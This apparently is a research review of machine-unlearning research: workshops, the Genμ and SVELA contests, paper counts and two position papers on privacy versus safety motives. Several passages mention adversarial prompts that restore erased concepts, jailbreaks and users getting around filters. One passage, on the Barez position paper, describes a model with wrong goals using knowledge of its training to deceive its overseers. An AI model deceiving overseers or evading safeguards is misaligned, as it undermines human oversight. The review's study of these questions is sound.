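| U&ME 2024 | ECCV, Milan, 29 September 2024 | Diego Garcia-Olano and others | – | OmnAI: "safe and compliant with regulations" | Mixed |
| U&ME 2025 | ICCV, Honolulu, 19 October 2025 | Kartik Thakral, Garcia-Olano, Tal Hassner, Iacopo Masi, Mayank Vatsa | IndiaAI and the Srijan Centre, for the Genμ contest | ICCV: "when safety risks are uncovered" | Mixed |
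| U&ME 2026 | ECCV, 8 September 2026 (European time) | Masi | – | None in the conference listing | Unclear |
| MUGen | ICML, Vancouver, 18 July 2025 | Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and three US universities | – | MUGen: "copyrighted data, PII, or hazardous knowledge" | Mixed |
| WIPE-OUT 2025 and 2026 | ECML-PKDD, Porto, 2025; Naples, 7 September 2026 | In 2026, Andrea D'Angelo, Claudio Savelli, Flavio Giobergia, Francesco Gullo, Giovanni Stilo | European Space Agency, for a related contest in 2026 | Savelli: "Privacy and Compliance in Machine Unlearning" | Privacy |
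| MUV | CVPR, Denver, June 2026 | Fabio Galasso, Masi, Bardh Prenkaj, Bernt Schiele | – | MUV: "privacy regulations and copyright compliance" | Mixed |
| Regulators' roundtable | No host conference, 17 July 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | – | Gray and Smith: "assisting global data protection and privacy policymakers" | Privacy |

"PII" means personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses. I count MUV as mixed because its organizers also wanted safe image and video generation, by which they meant avoiding copyrighted, explicit or biased pictures. That idea of safety is close to the Arizona project's and far from WMDP's. Only the MUGen organizers named hazardous knowledge. They also asked for "irreversible unlearning resistant to fine-tuning attacks", which is similar to Open Philanthropy's eligibility rule.

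Smaller workshops leaned toward privacy. TWYN's *Call for Papers* (2024) gave unlearning a track subtitled "The Role of Privacy in Computer Vision". STMUS (2025), a workshop on secure and trustworthy unlearning systems, asked for work on "data privacy and maintaining public trust". The Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Workshop (2025) grouped unlearning with differential privacy and privacy auditing. Organizers gave reasons for ten events, including these three and counting the two WIPE-OUT workshops separately. The reasons were about privacy for six events and mixed for the other four. No event's reasons were about safety or copyright alone.

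This count is only moderate evidence of what researchers worked on, since organizers lose nothing by listing many reasons. CVF's *Unlearning and Model Editing Workshop and Challenge* (2025) lists the five papers published from the second U&ME workshop. Judging by their titles, two are unrelated to unlearning. One is about storing a language model's working memory more compactly, and the other is about dividing images into regions. The remaining three are the organizers' paper on Genμ, one on shielding copyrighted material while an image generator is running, and one on making image models less biased.

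The ten events also represent fewer than ten separate communities, because some people took part in more than one. Masi helped organize both U&ME and MUV, and Savelli and Giobergia ran both WIPE-OUT 2 and SVELA. Sijia Liu, who shares one of Open Philanthropy's two unlearning grants, spoke at MUGen and was an invited speaker at MUV. Eleni Triantafillou, who had helped organize the 2023 NeurIPS contest, was also an invited speaker at MUV. Peter Hase, who also spoke at MUGen, worked for Schmidt Sciences, which funds Liu's project on reasoning models.

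### Genμ: removing concepts from an image generator

The 2025 U&ME workshop included a contest called Genμ, short for "generative machine unlearning". The contest's website lists IndiaAI, an Indian government programme, and the Srijan Centre as supporters of the team at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, but gives no amounts.

Teams in the Genμ Challenge started with Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model that generates images from written prompts, and a list of concepts to remove. A concept could be an object, an identity or a style (Vatsa, 2025, *Join us for the Genμ Challenge on Generative Machine Unlearning*). The organizers released the prompts but no images, for ethical and legal reasons. Teams could make a separate model for each concept, remove several concepts from one model at once, or remove them one after another as if responding to a series of requests. Teams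 that chose separate models had to submit 20.

The organizers scored each entry on five measures, all of which rise as the model improves. If the concept is "golden retriever", they work roughly as follows:

- **A_fgt (forgetting):** the model does not draw a golden retriever when a prompt asks for one.
- **A_ret (retention):** it still draws unrelated things, such as teapots.
- **A_adj (adjacent concepts):** it still draws other breeds of dog.
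- **A_ind (indirect prompts):** it does not draw a golden retriever when a prompt hints at one, for example by describing the dog without naming the breed.
- **A_adv (adversarial prompts):** it does not draw one even when an attacker has worded the prompt to bring the concept back.

The final "Erasing-Retention-Robustness" score is the harmonic mean of the five:

ERR = 5 / (1/A_fgt + 1/A_ret + 1/A_adj + 1/A_ind + 1/A_adv).

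A model that scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on the first four measures but only 0.20 against adversarial prompts would have an ordinary average of 0.71 but an ERR of 0.51. Raising the last measure to 0.70 would lift the ERR to 0.80. Resistance to attack therefore counted heavily, whereas the organizers of the 2023 contest and Amazon's contest didn't attack the models with prompts. U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge* (2025) describes an original plan in which the main score was a "Forgetting-Retention Score" and robustness was tested separately.

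Genμ ranked tied models by how little their weights had changed, which favours small adjustments over thorough removal. A Stable Diffusion model retrained from scratch without images of golden retrievers would differ from the original in nearly every weight, so it would lose a tie to a model that had only learned to avoid drawing them. The organizers had no retrained model for comparison, and the published scoring does not include further training to see whether the concept returns. Genμ is therefore a reasonable test of whether users can get round the unlearning with prompts, but it can't distinguish removal from suppression.

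The stated reasons also fit the task only partly. The website cites the GDPR and Canada's privacy act, as the 2023 contest's website did, but no one has a legal right to have a dog breed erased. Removing a person's identity would concern privacy, and removing an artist's style is closer to a copyright issue. *Genm* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the contest, gives the broader reasons of "privacy, copyright, and ethical use".

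The contest has no published result. The organizers set a deadline of 1 August 2025, but the website later marked every stage as "Still Open". At first, teams ran the scoring program themselves and uploaded the results to Kaggle. After technical problems there, the organizers decided to consider only the finished models that teams sent by email or through a form. The website says the winners will be announced "soon" and doesn't give the number of entrants.

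The Genμ Challenge offered its three best teams, of up to five people each, co-authorship of a scientific paper if they beat the baseline (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Thakral and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2025 with eight authors, including all five workshop organizers. Its abstract describes tests of existing methods but no winning entry. Perhaps no team had qualified by then, or the organizers plan another paper. Genμ has so far produced a benchmark but no evidence about which new methods work best.

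### SVELA: a contest in checking

SVELA ("Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers") was part of EVALITA 2026, a series of shared tasks on Italian language processing that ended with a conference in Bari in February. SVELA's organizers supplied language models that had already undergone unlearning, and teams had to work out what each model had forgotten.

In most unlearning contests, the organizers choose a test and teams submit models to pass it. A weak test can reward a bad model, as when Cyber for AI's badly damaged model earned an almost perfect membership inference score in Amazon's contest. In a contest on checking whether models have forgotten, the organizers produce the models, so they know the right answers, and teams compete to build the best test. The 2023 organizers had searched for the rule that best separated 512 unlearned models from 512 retrained ones, but SVELA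 teams had to judge one unlearned model at a time without a retrained model for comparison. That put them closer to the position of a regulator, or of someone like Anna who wants to know whether a company has honoured her request.

Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026), in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, used 800 invented film people, 200 each in Italian, Spanish, French and German. Each person had 20 facts, and each fact had one question. Lucrezia Bartoli, for example, was born in Florence in 1982 and collects stamps. For each model, every fact belonged to one of three classes:

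| Class | Meaning | Questions per language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | The model trained on the fact and should still know it | 2,560 | 64% |
| Forgotten | The model trained on the fact and later unlearned it | 640 | 16% |
| Never seen | The fact was never in the training data | 800 | 20% |

These classes add up to 4,000 questions per language. Savelli and colleagues give a total of 8,000, perhaps because they counted each question once for each of the two subtasks. In the first subtask, all the facts about a person belonged to the same class, and teams had to classify the person. In the second, teams had to classify each question separately, because a model might have retained Bartoli's birthplace, forgotten her phone number and never seen her email address.

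The organizers applied five unlearning methods to each of two small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference and preference optimization, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. Teams practised on some public models, then submitted code that the organizers also ran on hidden ones. According to the SVELA (2025) timetable, the organizers released development data on 22 September 2025 and extended the deadline for entries from 3 November to 8 December. Eight teams registered, four described their systems in papers, and the organizers received more than fifty valid submissions.

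The baseline used only the model's outputs. The model wrote 40 tokens in answer to a question, and at each token the baseline averaged the scores that the model gave to every word in its vocabulary. A simple statistical classifier then learned which patterns in these 40 averages went with each class. To classify a person, the baseline took a majority vote over the questions. Savelli and colleagues call it "intentionally naive", since the average is a poor indicator of whether the model knows the answer. The teams also used internal signals, such as which earlier words the model attends to or how uncertain it is about the next word.

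The organizers ranked teams by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 for a class such as "forgotten" is the harmonic mean of the fraction of facts labeled "forgotten" that really are and the fraction of all forgotten facts that the program finds. A perfect program scores 1. The table gives the results, including two rows calculated from the class shares for programs that never look at the model.

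| Entry | People, 1B model | People, 3B model | Questions, 1B model | Questions, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "retained" (calculated) | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Random guessing in proportion to the shares (calculated) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Eraserhead | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| ItaLib | 0.318 | 0.311 | did not enter | did not enter |
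| MALTO | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| priyam_saha17 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 |

In the guessing row, a program that says "forgotten" at random 16% of the time is right in 16% of those cases and finds 16% of the forgotten facts, so its F1 for that class is 0.16. The other two classes score 0.64 and 0.20, and the average is 0.333. The winner did slightly better than guessing on whole people, which may reflect a faint but real signal, and no better on single questions.

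The F1 scores for retained information, between about 0.64 and 0.78, do not show that any team could reliably recognize even the facts a model was supposed to know. Given the class shares, a program that always answers "retained" gets 0.78 for that class, and no entry beat it. The baseline came close to doing this on single questions, with 0.778 for retained facts and 0.004 for forgotten ones on the smaller model. Savelli and colleagues concluded from the scores that retained information is comparatively easy to detect, but the class shares are a simpler explanation.

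Successful unlearning could explain part of the checkers' low scores, but not all of it. If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, nobody could tell a forgotten fact from one the model had never seen. A good checker could still identify the retained facts and guess among the rest, which would give F1 scores of 1, 0.44 and 0.56, an average of 0.667. The winner's average was about half that.

Some of the unlearning methods may have damaged the retained knowledge too, as gradient ascent often does. The teams' code received a model and a set of questions, apparently without the right answers, so it could not check whether the model had Bartoli's birthplace right. A company checking its own model would know the answers and could compare the model with its earlier version. The research mentioned earlier, which detected traces of unlearning with up to 99% accuracy, also suggests that better checks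 are possible. SVELA is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot yet rely on a general-purpose classifier, but weak evidence that forgetting can't be verified. Savelli and colleagues call reliable verification "an open challenge". They also found that models trained with preference optimization were slightly easier to identify, probably because they give replies such as "I don't know".

The organizers justified SVELA mainly by citing the GDPR and the need for "privacy-preserving AI technologies" in Italian. The European Union's NextGenerationEU recovery fund financed it through an Italian research programme called FAIR. American grant databases miss European support of this kind.

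### The regulators' roundtable

Data-protection regulators would be obvious users of such checks. On 17 July 2025, the day before MUGen, the Future of Privacy Forum convened regulators from several parts of the world and academic experts. In their summary of the meeting, Gray and Smith thank four of the experts by name: A. Feder Cooper; Ken Ziyu Liu; Weijia Shi, who had helped build MUSE; and Pratyush Maini, TOFU's lead author. They do not attribute statements to individuals.

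The experts agreed that exact and approximate unlearning were still mainly research subjects and that developers did not routinely use either. Most developers relied on filters to keep unwanted material from users. This is some of the most direct evidence of what companies did in mid-2025, but it came from researchers, two of whom had published benchmarks on which most methods failed.

They also explained why even retraining from scratch can fail to remove information. If the training data includes "Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday" and "John's house is in Washington, DC", a model can work out where Lucy will be on Saturday, but a developer searching for documents that place her in Washington would find nothing to delete. Addresses are also hard to remove because people write them in many different ways.

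The experts advised regulators to choose verification tests that match the purpose of the unlearning. A developer who wants to stop a model reciting a novel should test for recitation, while one who wants to protect a person should test whether the model still reveals facts about them in any wording. One expert added that these tests give a probability, not a yes or no. This fits SVELA's results and makes it harder for a regulator to decide whether a company has complied.

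Some of the experts doubted the plan to hold deletion requests until the next scheduled retraining, because companies may update an existing model instead of training a new one, and removing a lot of data could make the new model worse. The experts suggested designing models for later deletion, for example by training first on uncontroversial data and saving a copy of the model before adding material that people might want removed. A developer could then go back to the saved copy, much as SISA does with its slices. One expert proposed paying or crediting people for their data instead.

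The meeting was held to help privacy regulators, and the group discussed safety mostly as an example of the side effects of unlearning. Removing dangerous information about biological weapons might make a model worse at general science, or even at writing essays. One expert argued that what a model stores matters even if the model seldom reveals it, because users can get around filters.

### No contest on hazardous knowledge

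No unlearning competition up to early October 2026 appears to have used hazardous knowledge. The 2023 contest used faces, and the three subtasks in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* covered invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. Genμ used visual concepts, and SVELA used invented film people. Savelli's call for WIPE-OUT 2 also mentions a Kaggle contest called "Neural Debris Removal in Streak Detection Models", supported by the European Space Agency. Judging by its title, the contest involves models that find the trails of satellites or debris in images of the sky.

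None of the organizers has explained the gap, so any reason is an inference. The most obvious, as with Amazon's contest, is the danger of giving harmful practice texts to anyone who registers. Invented data solves this problem for privacy, because a made-up phone number behaves like a real one and harms nobody, but removing made-up virology would show little about removing the real kind.

Cost is probably a factor too, because a serious test of whether hazardous knowledge has gone requires skilled people to try to restore it, and doing this for dozens of entries would be expensive. The organizers' interests may also matter. Google and Amazon, which have run contests, receive deletion requests and face copyright complaints, while the donors most worried about weapons have so far paid for a benchmark and for individual research groups. The Center for AI Safety was well placed to propose a contest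 at MUGen, but the workshop's programme consisted of talks, posters and a panel.

A contest could overcome these obstacles by letting teams practise on WMDP's public questions and using the withheld ones for the final scoring. Teams' code could run on the organizers' machines, as in Google's and Amazon's contests. The organizers would still have to pay for a red team.

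## Paper counts and position papers as evidence of a shift from privacy to safety

Published papers are better evidence of what researchers worked on than workshop calls and grant records, which show what organizers and funders hoped for. The number of papers on unlearning has grown very fast, but no published count appears to divide them by purpose. The evidence on whether safety has overtaken privacy therefore comes from keyword searches, the conferences where researchers publish, and two position papers, in which large groups of authors argue for a general view of the field.

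### Counting the papers

The most useful count is in an appendix by Bogen and colleagues, who searched arXiv, a website where many machine-learning researchers post papers before formal publication. They looked for words beginning with "unlearn" and for "model forgetting". On 4 December 2024 the search found 810 papers, the oldest from 1997. Of these, 428 were from 2024 and 382 from all earlier years. Only three were from 2017, after the EU had adopted the GDPR but before it took effect, so the law did not set off a wave of research by itself.

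Some of the 810 papers probably have nothing to do with making a model forget. Twenty date from before 2016, and some of these may use the word in another sense, since Cao and Yang introduced the name "machine unlearning" only in 2015. The search term "unlearn*" also matches "unlearnable", which describes data altered so that a model trained on it learns little of use. Such data prevents learning instead of reversing it. *SoK* (2026) reviews 187 works on machine unlearning and unlearnable data together.

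The search also misses papers that describe unlearning in other words, unless their abstracts also contain a search term. Guo and colleagues wrote about "certified data removal", and the reference list of *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes a paper called *Approximate data deletion from machine learning models*. If researchers who once wrote "data deletion" now write "unlearning", the count exaggerates the field's growth.

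A survey from five months earlier, *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* by Wang, Tian and colleagues, gives a larger number. Its search for "unlearning" in arXiv and four other databases on 7 July 2024 returned 972 papers, counting a paper more than once if several databases listed it. Removing duplicates, papers under six pages, papers from 2020 or earlier, and papers without the word in the title and abstract left 261, of which the survey reviews 103 from leading conferences and journals. The totals of 972 and 810 differ because the searches differ, and neither is an accurate count of research on making models forget.

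No comparable total for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. Xu, Du and colleagues reviewed work up to 25 August 2026, but they state that they have no counts from their screening. Six of the nine earlier reviews they list are about large language models, and all six date from 2025. This suggests the field remained active after the 2024 count, though the number of reviews is a poor measure of research output.

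Newer searches also tend to be narrower. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv only for titles containing both "unlearn*" and either "LLM" or "large language model". That search would miss both position papers discussed below, since neither title mentions language models.

### The 106 abstracts that mention the GDPR

Bogen and colleagues also searched the abstracts for "GDPR", "the right to be forgotten" and "RTBF". They found 106 matching papers, all from 2020 to 2024. They report this as 13.1% of the 790 papers posted since 2016, but 13.1% is the share of all 810 papers. The share of the 790 is 13.4%.

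They call the figure a lower bound because they did not search the full texts. The privacy count also omits one of the field's best-known privacy papers, the SISA paper, which cites the GDPR as a motivation. Its title, *Machine Unlearning*, matches the search, but it was first posted in 2019, and none of the 106 abstracts is that old.

An abstract can also be entirely about privacy without naming the law. *Unlearning Imperative* (Kang, Bui and colleagues, 2025) opens its abstract with the difficulty of ensuring that a language model permanently forgets private information. It discusses the GDPR only in the body of the paper, so its abstract would not have counted. Wang and colleagues' abstract would have counted because it opens with the right to be forgotten.

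The figure also doesn't show a trend, because Bogen and colleagues do not break it down by year. Suppose about 350 of the papers date from 2020 to 2023. If 70 of those and 36 of the 2024 papers mentioned the law, the share fell from 20% to 8%. If the counts were 45 and 61, it rose slightly, from 13% to 14%. Both cases add up to 106. The other 87% of papers are not all about safety, since many deal with copyright, poisoned data or purely technical questions, and some concern privacy without using those words.

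### Did unlearning outgrow the rest of AI research?

More than half of the papers in the count date from 2024, but AI research as a whole was growing quickly. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main body for language-processing research. Papers on generative AI rose from about 900 in 2022 (15% of the total) to about 9,000 in 2025 (50%). Papers on AI safety rose from about 600 (9%) to more than 2,000 (12%) over the same period.

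Bogen and colleagues give no number for 2023, so growth from one year to the next has to be estimated. If a field's output multiplies by g every year and reaches N papers this year, all earlier years together produced

N/g + N/g² + N/g³ + … = N/(g − 1).

The number of papers from 2024 divided by the number from all earlier years is therefore g − 1. For unlearning, 428/382 is 1.12, so g is about 2.1. If researchers kept posting at the same rate for the last four weeks of 2024, the year's total was about 460 and g is 2.2.

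The method can be checked on language model research, for which yearly figures exist. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), there were 7,109 such papers in 2024 and 9,084 in the five years before. The formula gives a growth factor of 1.78, and the actual factor from 2023 to 2024 was 1.84, so the estimate is good enough for a rough comparison.

| Subject | Papers | Growth per year |
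|---|---|---|
| All papers at the venues Chalkidis and Søgaard searched | 6,000–6,700 in 2022 (calculated from their percentages); 18,000 in 2025 | about 1.4 times |
| AI safety, same venues | about 600 in 2022; over 2,000 in 2025 | about 1.5 times |
| Large language models | 2,027 in 2022; 7,109 in 2024 | about 1.9 times |
| Generative AI, same venues as the first row | about 900 in 2022; about 9,000 in 2025 | about 2.2 times |
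| Unlearning, on arXiv | 382 before 2024; 428 in 2024 | about 2.1 times (estimated) |

Unlearning research grew much faster than AI research as a whole and faster than AI-safety research, but at about the same rate as generative AI research. The comparison is rough because the years differ and because anyone can post a paper on arXiv, while conferences select theirs. A difference of 0.1 between two rows is therefore meaningless, but the gap between 2.1 and 1.5 is probably real.

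The growth in unlearning research most likely came from language models and image generators, which attracted researchers and gave them new things to remove, including personal details, novels and knowledge of viruses. That would increase both privacy and safety work. If a general rise in concern about safety had caused the growth, unlearning would probably have grown at about the same rate as safety research, but it grew faster.

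"AI safety" in this comparison also covers much more than preventing weapons. Chalkidis and Søgaard include hate speech, unfairness, violent or sexual content, and factual errors. The most common topics were factual errors and misinformation, along with discrimination and hate speech, while far fewer papers covered malicious uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. So even outside unlearning, most safety research published at these conferences has little to do with hazardous knowledge.

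### From security conferences to language conferences

Cao and Yang presented their 2015 paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and Amazon's researchers published their benchmark, LUME, ten years later at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Some well-known papers and events in between do not fit the idea that the field left the security community and, with it, the privacy motive.

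| Work | Venue | Main field of the venue | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Yang | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2015 | Security | Privacy, security and usability |
| Ginart and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2019 | Machine learning | Privacy |
| Guo and colleagues | ICML, 2020 | Machine learning | Data stewardship |
| Bourtoule and colleagues | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2021 | Security | Privacy |
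| Google's face-photograph contest | NeurIPS, 2023 | Machine learning | Privacy |
| MUGen workshop | ICML, 2025 | Machine learning | Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge |
| LUME | EMNLP, 2025 | Language processing | Privacy and copyright |

Machine-learning conferences have accepted work on unlearning since 2019, when the motivation was still almost entirely data protection. ICML later hosted a workshop that named hazardous knowledge, so the same conference has served both privacy and safety research. LUME, which appeared at a language conference, contains no hazardous knowledge.

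Security researchers are still active in the field. The 2026 review *SoK* searched four leading security conferences as well as machine learning and computer vision conferences. *Inexact unlearning needs more careful evaluations to avoid a false sense of privacy* appeared in 2025 at an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Where unlearning papers are published depends more on the kind of model they study than on whether their purpose is privacy or safety. The 49 papers on image classification that Li and colleagues reviewed came from security, machine-learning and computer-vision venues. Kang and colleagues, whose review is entirely about privacy, found most of the work on language models on arXiv, followed by the ACL's archive of language-processing papers and then by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

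The methods also changed. Earlier approaches, such as SISA and rewriting algorithms as sums, require a developer to organize training in advance, which is similar to designing a secure computer system. Most methods for language models train a finished model a little further. Reviewers at machine-learning and natural-language-processing conferences are used to judging that kind of work, whatever its purpose.

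However, the way Kang and colleagues searched for papers biases their evidence about the purpose of unlearning research. Besides being about unlearning, a paper had to contain at least one term from a list that included "privacy", "data leak", "robustness" and "trust". A paper on removing knowledge of viruses would have been included only if it mentioned attacks, robustness or trust. Their review shows that privacy work was still plentiful in 2025, but it can't show what share of the field that work made up.

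### Two position papers with no author in common

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* grew out of a workshop in Washington on generative AI and law. Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project, and the paper has 37 authors. Eighteen listed Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft Research as an employer. Others included legal scholars at Stanford, Cornell, Berkeley and West Virginia University, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. Several had worked on unlearning for years, including Nicolas Papernot and Christopher Choquette-Choo from the SISA group, Seth Neel, who helped write *Descent-to-Delete*, and Eleni Triantafillou, an organizer of Google's contest.

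The other paper, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 20 January 2025. It has 19 authors, about half of them at the University of Oxford. The rest came mostly from other universities and research institutes, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mila in Montreal, and universities in Tübingen, Copenhagen, Tel Aviv, Valencia and Singapore. Two of the 19 listed the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation. None listed a large AI company or a law school, and the two papers share no authors.

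Bogen and colleagues argue that lawyers and engineers expect unlearning to do things it can't do. They identify five mismatches:

1. Suppressing an output does not remove training data, so it probably would not satisfy a law that requires removal.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the model stops producing similar outputs.
3. A model differs from its outputs, which also depend on what the user types in.
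4. Outputs differ from what people do with them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction.
5. Unlearning may change other things the model knows, often unpredictably.

They apply these points to copyright, privacy and safety, and give none of the three priority. In one copyright example, an artist sues because an image generator produces something like her work, and the company retrains the model without her pictures. If the new model still produces similar images, the company may argue that her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies or imitations of her pictures may remain in the training data. A large change after retraining would not prove her case either, since two models trained on identical data can give different results.

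They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, because perfect removal is unlikely and they expect little technical improvement soon. They also advise researchers to test a method against the particular law or policy it is meant to serve.

Barez and colleagues start from the hope that unlearning will make AI safer and conclude that it can't be a complete solution. Their main distinction is between removing data and controlling capabilities. Removing data means erasing the effect of particular, identifiable records. Controlling capabilities means preventing a model from doing something, such as helping to plan a chemical attack, whatever it learned the skill from. They consider four uses:

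- **Hazardous knowledge.** A model that has unlearned one way to synthesize a dangerous chemical may work it out again from ordinary chemistry, or find another route.
- **Jailbreaks.** Unlearning can reduce the effect of poisoned training data, but some ways around a model's safeguards exploit abilities that it needs for normal work.
- **Values and goals.** A model's values emerge from everything it has learned, so nobody can reliably correct them by deleting selected knowledge.
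- **Privacy and legal compliance.** Barez and colleagues call this the "most viable application", because the developer removes specific data.

Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about one part of the third use. Some language models know a good deal about how their developers train and test them, and a model with the wrong goals could use what it knows to deceive its overseers. Barez and colleagues suggest that new methods might remove this knowledge. Open Philanthropy gave a similar example in its guide for applicants later that year.

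The two groups largely agree on the limits of unlearning. Both argue that dangerous abilities can come from harmless information, that removing such information would damage useful knowledge, and that a good score on one test proves little. Both describe unlearning as one tool among several. Their agreement is somewhat more convincing because they had different interests. Developers facing deletion requests and lawsuits have reason to want unlearning to work for privacy and copyright, while safety researchers have reason to want it to remove knowledge that could help people make weapons. But their judgements rest partly on the same experiments. Both cite a 2024 study by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on recovering unlearned knowledge, and Yangsibo Huang, one of its authors, also signed Bogen and colleagues' paper.

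The two groups differ most on privacy. Bogen and colleagues think that even a simple deletion request raises hard questions, such as how to find every picture of a person in a huge dataset. Barez and colleagues say much less about this because other surveys cover it, but they note that the law treats deletion as either complete or not, while tests give only probabilities. These positions are compatible, since privacy can be the most promising use of unlearning and still be difficult. Bogen and colleagues' account of the details of deletion is more reliable, because their group included privacy lawyers and people who had built deletion methods.

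Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, three of the safety group's authors, later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data. That work fits the doubts they had expressed about unlearning, but those doubts may not be why they took it up.

### Replaced, added or renamed?

Outside the small part of the field that AI-safety donors fund, there is little support for the claim that safety has replaced privacy as the reason for unlearning. Recent reviews still treat data protection as a current concern. Barez and colleagues, who had good reason to stress safety, wrote in 2025 that privacy and data removal had been the main focus of research so far. A review by Kang and colleagues later that year is about private information. In 2026, Shankar and colleagues listed personal data first among five threats, and Xu and Du's group put privacy first in their table of purposes. Most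 workshop organizers still cited privacy, and the public grants had no single purpose.

There is much better evidence that researchers added safety to their older reasons for unlearning. In 2024, Wang and colleagues listed privacy as the foremost demand, followed by the need to forget outdated data and protection against attackers who tamper with a model. Their list did not include removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about viruses. In 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues listed seven purposes: privacy, copyright, safety and secrecy, correcting errors and bias, updating facts, controlling AI agents, and studying how models learn. They recommend different tests for each purpose. For privacy, they say developers should check that every copy of the data is gone, including copies in an agent's memory. For safety, developers should first test whether an attacker can restore the removed skill.

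One could also argue that only the vocabulary has changed. Cao and Yang were already removing an attacker's examples from malware detectors in 2015. Researchers now use the same few methods, such as training a model to do worse on chosen text, for both phone numbers and virology. Shankar and colleagues describe memorized personal data as an "attack surface", although a decade earlier they might have called it a matter of data-protection rights. Bogen and colleagues make the stronger point that many methods now called unlearning only steer a model's outputs, and resemble the techniques developers already used to align models with human wishes. Part of the rise in the number of papers may therefore be older kinds of work under a newer name, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

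But renaming can't explain why privacy and safety need different tests, or why a method can pass one and fail the other. Shankar and colleagues overlook this difference in their own scheme. Their strictest standard, "true forgetting", requires a model to match one retrained without the forget set. They apply it to hazardous knowledge and ask less for personal data. Yet the standard comes from deletion requests, and both position papers explain that it is a poor guarantee against danger because a retrained model may still put the dangerous knowledge together from the remaining texts.

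Addition is thus the best-supported account, with some renaming mixed in, but the proportion is unknown. Someone could estimate it with modest work by drawing 200 unlearning abstracts at random from each year and recording the reason their authors give. If 15% of a year's papers were about hazardous knowledge, this sample would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Bogen and colleagues have already sorted all 810 of their papers into categories by hand to help with their literature review, but their appendix doesn't give the number in each.
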